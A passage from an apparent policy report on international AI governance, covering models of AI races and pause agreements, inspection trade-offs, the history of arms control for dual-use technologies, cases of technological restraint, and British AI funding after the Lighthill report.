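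More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. The effect of information also depends on decisiveness (m). In the main example, which has high enmity, letting states see each other's capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but they cut safety to win when they discover they are close. In a very decisive race, the second effect is stronger.

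Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. With Sputnik, information had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a small lead, and the Americans sped up a space program they had given low priority. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

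Whether publishing AI capabilities makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. Publication should help if nobody knows which research will succeed, but it could make the race more dangerous once success depends on spending slightly more or testing slightly less. Capabilities are also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

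Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side's experiments can cause a disaster, even if that side loses. These races seem closer to AI development, since companies in both countries run risky experiments before anyone has won. Each state then gains less from its own caution, so both become less careful. Safety also falls when a democracy faces an autocracy that cares less about disasters, because the democracy takes less care in response.

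A laggard does not always join the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a country that is behind will leave a risky technology alone until it has drawn level with the leader, if hostility between the two is moderate or its own capability is low. The leader can also pay the laggard to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If coming first brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

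### The danger of being inspected

Inspections can deter cheating on an arms control agreement, but they can also expose a country's military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is why such agreements are rare, even when both sides could gain from one. A visit that confirms a base has no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base, or reveal that the army there is weak.

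One model has a state that might secretly arm and another that might monitor it. For an agreement to work, the inspected state must be open enough for the other to catch cheating reasonably often, but closed enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Suppose deterring a cheater takes a 50% chance of detection, but any access that gives more than a 30% chance would make an attack attractive. Then no level of access would meet both requirements, even though both states would be better off disarmed.

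Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off between transparency and security, the two states can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can open up until cheating is no longer worthwhile. In their account, distrust, the usual explanation for failed negotiations, prevents an agreement only when openness is dangerous. They trace the problem through several real negotiations, including Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after the Gulf War. The arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

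The trade-off is mild when inspectors need to visit only a few large sites that hold no other secrets. It is severe when the forbidden activity is small, quick to move or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near things the state wants to hide. A state can also avoid the trade-off by agreeing only to limits that the other side can check with satellites and spies instead of inspectors.

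AI has some features of both cases. Large data centres are few and visible, but checking what their chips are doing could expose other secrets. The same building may also handle intelligence work or store a company's most valuable algorithms. An agreement that covered only chips in purely commercial data centres would expose less, but it would leave governments free to train models elsewhere.

### How long a pause can last

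Gan asks how long an agreement between two countries could last. Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development for five years, partly prompted the question. His answer depends on how fast a follower that cheated could overtake a leader that had stopped.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the passage of knowledge from the leader to those behind it. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the follower's own research adds a constant amount a per month, its total progress is a + δG per month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

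Suppose the follower is 100 points behind the leader and gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that pace it would close the gap in six months, so its lag is six months. But once the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. At 50 points, diffusion adds only about 6.7 points a month. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

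Gan's full version also lets research speed up as models improve and compute grows. It runs from the point when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get from the first point to the second in 18 months. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower again needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

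The leader can slow down without being overtaken, as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's example, this takes only about 0.85% of the leader's compute. By this measure, Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap would easily keep the leader ahead. But slowing down would shrink the gap, leaving the leader less time to react if it later stopped altogether.

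Suppose both countries pause, meaning they stop making models more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret program would run twice as fast if it started a year later. After 12 months of the pause, the follower could catch the halted leader in 8.6 months instead of 12. After 24 months, it would need 5.7.

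Inspectors must therefore work faster as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that inspections cost each country 27/N, where N is the average number of months they would take to discover a continuing breach. Before paying for inspections, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5, and N must be at least 18. With N at 18, inspectors have a 32% chance of finding a breach within about 6.9 months. If the response window is shorter than that, deterrence costs each country more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

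| Months into the pause | Follower's response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Payoff after paying for inspections | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months by month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain cooperation. If inspections cost half as much, a 3.4-month window is enough, and the countries can cooperate through month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that started cheating then could catch up. If inspections cost twice as much, the countries need a 13.8-month window, which is longer than the one they start with, so the agreement never begins.

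The agreement shortens to 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to resume work after discovering a breach, and to 10.9 months if it needs two. It also lasts only 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months. In Gan's equations, the window would not shrink at all if compute stopped growing. Limiting new chips during a pause would therefore help keep the pause stable and reduce the compute overhang when it ends.

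The countries can also agree to match each other's safety research and check that they do. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so in Gan's example it lasts until month 25.5. That is still far short of Plan A's five years, although Plan A would pause at a much higher level of capability than this calculation assumes.

The minimum inspections needed to deter a follower at the start leave a 68% chance that a breach goes undiscovered until too late. Gan considers this enough because he assumes governments weigh gains and losses by their average value. A government that insisted on catching nine out of ten breaches would have to pay about 5.2 at the same prices, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. It would probably refuse the agreement unless inspections became much cheaper.

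### Why closer rivals have less time

The main example gives the leader a large advantage. The leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its compute. The follower depends mostly on copying, which becomes less useful as it catches up.

A follower with more compute of its own keeps advancing at full strength and speeds up as both countries add chips. When Gan keeps the six-month lag but lowers diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress from 81% to 41%, the follower catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the countries cannot support an agreement unless inspections become cheaper. If inspections cost half the original amount, the countries could at least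 start one.

So knowing how far China lags is not enough to work out how much time the United States has. If the leader halts, a rival that is six months behind and relies on copying takes much longer to overtake it than an equally distant rival that does its own work.

When countries have equal capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. They can still cooperate if a small lead isn't decisive. If a country must gain 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to beat its rival, they can cooperate until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, they can't cooperate at all at the original cost.

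### What the dates rest on

Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month period of rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgments for a worked example. His dates are therefore not forecasts. The 81% share follows from the same judgments rather than from measurement, because he chose a diffusion rate to fit them. He also chose the price of inspections and the values of survival and control, and he says no evidence guides those two values.

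The leader could also cheat, and Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortened that time too, cooperation could end at month 12.4. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

Gan also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause has lost. But in his example, a follower that cheats from the first day and passes the halted leader still finishes second, because it has nobody left to copy and the leader restarts on schedule with far more compute, reaching the final milestone at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's secret advance would gain it little. The shrinking window is therefore most worrying if a country can use a temporary lead to do something irreversible.

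Perceived danger can undermine an agreement if it is too high or too low. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the AI Futures Project scenario implies about 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but the countries could support cooperation only until month 10.4. If the scenario carries much less danger, cooperation is worth less. With the danger of full-speed development at 25%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the original inspection cost.

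Even when every condition holds, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. The inspections make cooperation possible, but each government still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

Gan counts the resources spent on inspections but leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, while they include that risk and treat the inspection budget as negligible. A real agreement would involve both. Since doubling the cost of inspections is enough to rule out cooperation in Gan's example, a moderate fear of spying could have the same effect. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. On the other hand, better verification technology would make inspections less expensive, and countries that expected to renew their agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

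### Slowing one country while the other races

Gan also tests rules that the leader might adopt alone. Several resemble the AI Futures Project's domestic proposals, including a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that companies must do AI research with older models. Considered by themselves, these two rules lower the chance that the leader's development causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively.

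With a follower racing alongside, the total danger can move the other way:

| Leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
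| AI research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling does badly because it slows the leader most when models are already powerful. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries operate highly dangerous systems at once, and the follower does less safety research. The rule about older models has a similar effect. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is the same kind of rule, but it is short, which should limit any such effect. A fixed split of compute spreads the delay over the whole period, in which most models are less dangerous, and also allows more safety research.

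These results are a good reason to test how a domestic rule would work against a foreign rival before adopting it. But the first column assumes that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the risk ceiling is no worse than racing at full speed, and the rule about older models is slightly better. Most of the benefit of a pause also disappears. Even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe without the assumption, compared with 7% with it.

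The leader can gain time by slowing the follower instead. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting algorithms from theft, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what restrictions on hardware might do, lengthens it to 13.3. Sharing safety research makes the follower's AI less dangerous. If both countries develop AI to completion and the leader spends 7.7% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal pace, and to 35% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

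## The record of limits on earlier dual-use technologies

How much an inspection costs and how many secrets it reveals depend on what the inspectors are looking for. A battleship takes years to build and is easy to tell from a civilian ship, while a fermentation tank can produce a vaccine one month and a pathogen the next. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that such differences help explain which dual-use technologies governments have managed to limit. Vaynman had earlier studied the trade-off between transparency and security with Coe, and *Dual Use Deception* examines which technologies make that trade-off severe.

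### Telling weapons from civilian goods

The theory rests on two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how much military and civilian production differ, where and how owners deploy the technology, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

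Integration is how deeply a technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper and people find more uses for it. Nuclear technology is important but poorly integrated because it does a few expensive jobs in isolated places, whereas drones do many cheap jobs almost everywhere.

Suppose two countries agree to give up armed drones but keep all the others. Armed and unarmed drones look alike, so inspectors have to visit civilian factories to check that nobody is building armed ones. There they can also learn how the country makes its permitted military drones, which buildings to bomb in a war, and how a commercial manufacturer designs its power systems. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, where low distinguishability makes close inspection necessary and high integration makes it dangerous.

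Governments can still verify limits on a technology that has only one of the two problems. If its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart but it has few uses, they can let inspectors in, because the inspectors would see little else. If it has many uses but its military form is obvious, they can check from a distance.

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and split technologies whose properties changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes. Counting the outcomes in their table gives this result:

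| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, both with agreements | 16 episodes, all with agreements, 3 of them imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements | 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

Distinguishability clearly matters. All 18 episodes with an easily distinguished technology led to some limit, compared with four of the other 11. The counts are much weaker evidence about integration, since the difference between three out of six and one out of five could easily be due to chance. How countries checked their agreements is better evidence for integration. They accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants, but for aircraft and armoured vehicles they confined inspectors to certain ports, zones or periods.

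Vaynman and Volpe also rated how well their own cases support the theory, and some of the ratings are generous. For motor vehicles, one of the five episodes in the dead zone, they list no agreement and no attempt at one. They count this as strong support, but governments may simply not have wanted to limit lorries.

They don't claim that technology decides everything. Politics can undo even an agreement about missiles, which are among the easiest weapons to distinguish. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

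### Rockets, satellites and battleships

Two Cold War cases are more convincing than the counts, because the technology changed while the same two rivals were negotiating.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for their space program and their military missiles. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

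By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. The United States and the Soviet Union had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. They had other reasons to agree, including the scare of the Cuban missile crisis and more equal arsenals. Better satellites may have helped, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focused on the differences between the rockets themselves.

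Satellites changed in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise one. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to dock in orbit, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites. When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

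Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian systems. The talks had already stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the American and Soviet governments had signed a treaty limiting missiles. This timing counts against the view of some historians that the talks failed because relations between the superpowers worsened. The contrast between the missile treaty and the failed talks is the best evidence in the study that the technology itself made a difference.

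Even a limit that is easy to check may not last. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without any inspectors, since anyone watching a shipyard could see heavy guns and armour. Japan still built some cruisers heavier than it admitted, and in 1934 announced that it would leave.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Attempts to limit nuclear weapons began before anyone had built one. After the discovery of fission in 1938, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which concludes that Szilárd's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first bombs.

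In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other explanations in the works Hatz reviews include early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Neither of Vaynman and Volpe's properties explains this failure very well. Nuclear technology had few uses and inspectors could have checked it, but the Soviets did not want to stop while they were behind.

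The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required less of the strongest countries. The five that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and the other members promised not to acquire any. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other, which gave them a shared interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

Members may still produce enriched uranium or plutonium for peaceful purposes. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about military secrets beyond the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because this would give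 the Soviets less reason to attack.

Inspectors can still miss a secret program. In 2002, an exiled opposition group exposed nuclear work that Iran had been hiding. The IAEA then inspected and found violations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The deal broke down despite good verification. The United States withdrew in 2018 even though inspectors were reporting that Iran complied, and Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

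### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily and consult one another if they suspect a violation. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, partly because his government saw little military use for it when it had nuclear weapons.

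The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a large weapons program. Other countries learned the details from defectors, because the convention provided no way to discover them. The Soviet and US governments evidently disagreed about how useful the weapons were, so a country that gives up a weapon it doesn't want cannot assume its rival doesn't want it either. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the convention, according to Wasil and colleagues, because inspections could have exposed companies' proprietary information.

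Limits on chemical weapons have a better record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war, which is the easiest part to observe. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans making and owning them, and requires members to destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 members, inspects chemical plants, investigates alleged attacks and supervises the destruction of stocks. After joining, Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed the inspectors, and it lost some of its rights as a member.

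Armies had few uses for poison gas and left it to specialised units. But the civilian chemical industry is enormous, and companies insisted on limits to inspections to protect their trade secrets.

The theory does not easily explain the contrast between the two conventions. Vaynman and Volpe score modern biological weapons and chemical weapons identically, as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the technologies with few uses. Moving chemical weapons to the dead zone would make agreements about as common there as among the hard-to-distinguish technologies with few uses. Moving biological weapons out instead would leave the dead zone with no agreements. A more practical explanation for the contrast may be that an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and factories and bunkers to make and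 store it, but can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample.

### Blinding lasers and recombinant DNA

In 1995 governments agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. They acted before any army had come to rely on such weapons, although China had offered one for sale and the United States had developed prototypes. The ban has no inspections, and there is no well-documented breach. It was easy to accept because armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they have many other ways to disable soldiers. The ban is a good precedent for prohibiting a narrow type of weapon early, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would give up something they badly want.

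Biologists limited their own research in 1974. They had just learned to combine DNA from different species and feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. A committee led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About seven months later, some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the laboratories it funded, with local committees to check compliance.

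Researchers expected great scientific and commercial value from recombinant DNA, so the pause on that research is one of the few cases in which people paused something they wanted. Compliance with the rules that followed was not perfect, and in 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted using a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. The pause was also short, a fairly small group of academics did most of the research, and the government paid for much of it. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons program used the same new techniques.

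| Case | What it limited | Who checked | Known cheating | How useful the technology seemed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Number and size of warships | Each country's own intelligence | Japan understated the weight of cruisers | Very useful |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international body, had the plan succeeded | None, since it never began | Decisive |
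| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA | Iran, among others | Decisive |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and owning biological weapons | Nobody | Soviet Union | Of little use to the US, valuable to the Soviets |
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Risky DNA experiments | Funders and local committees | At least one American laboratory | Very useful for science and business |
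| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–89 | Weapons against satellites | No agreed method | None, since talks failed | Useful and dangerous to both sides |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, owning and using chemical weapons | International inspectors | Syria | Useful for a few missions |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | Nobody | No well-documented breach | Of limited use |

### Do we undercount restraint?

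Governments and companies have also dropped technologies without signing a treaty. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas describes a surprising number of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many contemporaries thought they were inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidates and says that many still need much more analysis.

Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a weapon for spreading radioactive material. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

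Maas thinks we underestimate how common such decisions are. A new weapon attracts attention, while a rejected proposal may survive only as a memo in a closed archive, if anyone wrote it down. Even when historians know about a rejected technology, they may conclude in hindsight that it would never have worked, and so miss a real decision to hold back.

One objection is that many of these technologies really were impractical. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, apparently because nobody had thought of it rather than because they chose not to use it. Maas suggests that American buyers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but heavy batteries and short range look at least as important.

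The reasons a program ended are easy to misread, even when a treaty bans it. The United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against using the weather as a weapon. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era, but public exposure probably did more to end this one.

Maas accepts much of this. He says some decision-makers thought a technology was unworkable, too costly or redundant, and others stopped because of political instability or infighting. He finds real concern about risks, treaties or reputation in only "a few cases". Those few cases still count against the view that people always build whatever they can.

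Historians undercount restraint when people gave up a technology without leaving a record, and overcount it when they include technologies that had little to offer. They also don't know how many opportunities for restraint there were. Suppose 120 of the 160 candidates turned out to be useless or unaffordable. The remaining 40 would be impressive out of 200 valuable but dangerous technologies that people had considered, but much less so out of 20,000. The list can show that restraint is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely restraint is.

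The most relevant cases for AI are those in which people held back from a technology that worked and promised a large advantage. The abandoned nuclear programs come closest, but many of those countries had a powerful ally to protect them, and the superpowers pressed some into joining the NPT. A country that drops its own program also doesn't stop other countries' programs.

Maas expects restraint to be harder with AI. He thinks earlier technologies were easier to give up when they required long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI companies sell each new model while they work on the next, and several of them compete.

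### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look the same from outside and differ only in their code, so inspectors would need to examine how the systems work. But AI will be part of so many weapons and products that governments will fear what even a limited inspection could reveal. They conclude that the obstacles to controlling AI are "insurmountable".

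This prediction by Vaynman and Volpe concerns a type of technology they left out of their test. Their 29 episodes exclude components, such as microprocessors, and technologies whose main military use is to improve weapons, such as electricity. No treaty has limited these technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that governments had little to gain from trying. Governments would have much more to gain from limiting AI if it could cause a catastrophe.

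Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, takes a closer look. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, applies the two properties to foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models belong to this group. He agrees that they are highly integrated, but finds that distinguishability varies a lot between the parts of a system:

| Part of the system | How easily outsiders can tell military from civilian |
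|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very hard |
| Training data | Hard |
| Compute | Hard to moderate |
| Model capabilities | Harder as models become more general |
| Software built on the model | Moderate |
| Military hardware | Easy |

The same algorithm can serve a hospital or an army, so it reveals little about the intended use. The data used in the first phase of training is also too general to reveal much, but a company or army may later train the model on material for a particular job. A collection of satellite pictures of missile launchers, for example, would reveal a good deal. Chips are only a partial clue. Weapons in the field often need durable chips more than fast ones, so they tend to use older designs, but the fastest chips could serve both military and civilian research.

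Hickey therefore thinks governments have a better chance of limiting weapons than models. Limits on weapons would still leave a gap, because an inspector who approves a drone cannot easily confirm which model it will run next week. He also suggests that governments test each other's models, much as they once let each other fly over their territory to look for military activity. They would presumably be less willing to share models trained on secret data.

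These difficulties matter most for an agreement that allows civilian AI and forbids military AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids them because its limits on training apply to everyone, so inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a model was meant for civilian or military use. Hickey objects that controls on compute are crude because they hold back civilian and military work alike, but anyone who wants to slow AI capabilities in general would want that effect.

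The agreement would still have to overcome the problem of integration, because the data centres inspectors visit may hold other secrets. It would also require governments to give up civilian benefits that earlier arms control agreements usually tried to protect.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Governments could, for example, forbid certain cyberattacks and watch for their effects without needing access to anyone's code. But they could respond only after the damage has happened. That may be acceptable for an attack on a bank, but not for an irreversible loss of control over AI.

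### The nuclear analogy

People who want to limit AI often compare it to nuclear technology. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. Both also depend on physical inputs that few suppliers can provide, such as enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs and advanced chips for frontier AI models. Hickey notes that only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Hatz cites the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear agreements if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

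Critics object that nuclear weapons have one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, it changes faster than international organisations can respond, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Chips also give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. And unlike a bomb, a trained model can be copied as a file of parameters, without the chips that produced it.

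Nuclear inspectors also have better instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that tells one type of missile from another by the neutrons it emits, with little disruption to the base. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers are trying to explain what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

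*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the strongest case against comparing AI with earlier dual-use technologies. It rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on all eight dimensions it considers. For example, it describes the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as separable and those of AI as completely inseparable. It also describes AI software as impossible to observe.

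Some of these contrasts are too sharp. Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. Hickey notes that military drones and office assistants use different kinds of models. The table also lists low barriers to entry for AI, which may be true of small models, but a frontier model needs a huge data centre that is difficult to hide. The difference in economic value is harder to dismiss. Most countries could give up the bomb and keep nuclear power, whereas a strict limit on AI training would deprive them of better products as well as better weapons. Finke compares AI to environmental problems as well as nuclear ones because protecting the environment also requires countries to accept economic losses.

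Hatz argues that failed nuclear policies and differences between the technologies can be instructive, whereas most critics assume that the comparison is useful only if a nuclear institution would work for AI too. The Baruch Plan suggests that a country that is behind will distrust any agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. Scher and colleagues took the opening article of the NPT as a precedent for theirs, but their agreement would bind the leaders as well. This could make it look fairer to the countries behind, but it would also require a sacrifice from the leaders that the NPT never did.

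Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that even security that tight would not stop the most important ideas in AI from leaking. A leader in AI that relied on secrecy to keep its rivals behind, and postponed its safety research until just before it built very powerful AI, would therefore have little time for that research.

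Governments also shared the shock of the bomb. Between 1944 and 1951, serious politicians discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The United States presented the Baruch Plan ten months after Hiroshima. Governments took another 22 years to agree on the NPT, and by then five countries had the bomb.

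## What happened when research money was cut

Governments can stop funding research without a treaty. They have done so several times, and each cut is a rough natural experiment in slowing a field. How much a cut slowed the field depended on who else could fund the work and how soon they did.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh was one of the few centres of AI research in the world. A large grant from the Science Research Council, a government body, paid for its first AI department (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*). The American computer scientist John McCarthy called the council the main funder of British university science (*Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*), so the researchers had few alternatives. Business could not replace the council's money. Two of the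 researchers had started a company in 1969 to sell a programming language, but development cost more than the market would pay (Howe, 2007, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*).

When the council heard that the department's founders were quarrelling about the purpose of AI, it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. His report, published in 1973, supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain but harshly criticised basic work on robots and language. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill doubted that AI was a valid field at all. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from archives that the council had steered him at the outset, so his review was less independent than it appeared.

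Alan Bundy, who had come to Edinburgh in 1971, remembers a "drastic reduction in funding for AI" around the world (Bundy, 2019, in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*). Howe, who later ran the department, describes a loss of confidence that lasted a decade in Britain and was milder in the United States. The department had four academic staff by 1979. It grew to 15 after the government launched the Alvey Programme in 1983, which funded joint projects between companies and universities.

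The staff numbers probably exaggerate the damage. One founder had left in 1970, before the report, and another moved to Sussex. The university gave a third his own unit, and two theorists joined Edinburgh's computer scientists in 1979. Several of these people continued similar research elsewhere. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh by ending the feuds, though he had an obvious interest in defending it.

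Work that needed little money also continued. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Competition from that project led Britain to restore funding through Alvey, so research that survived the cut helped to reverse it.

### The end of Strategic Computing

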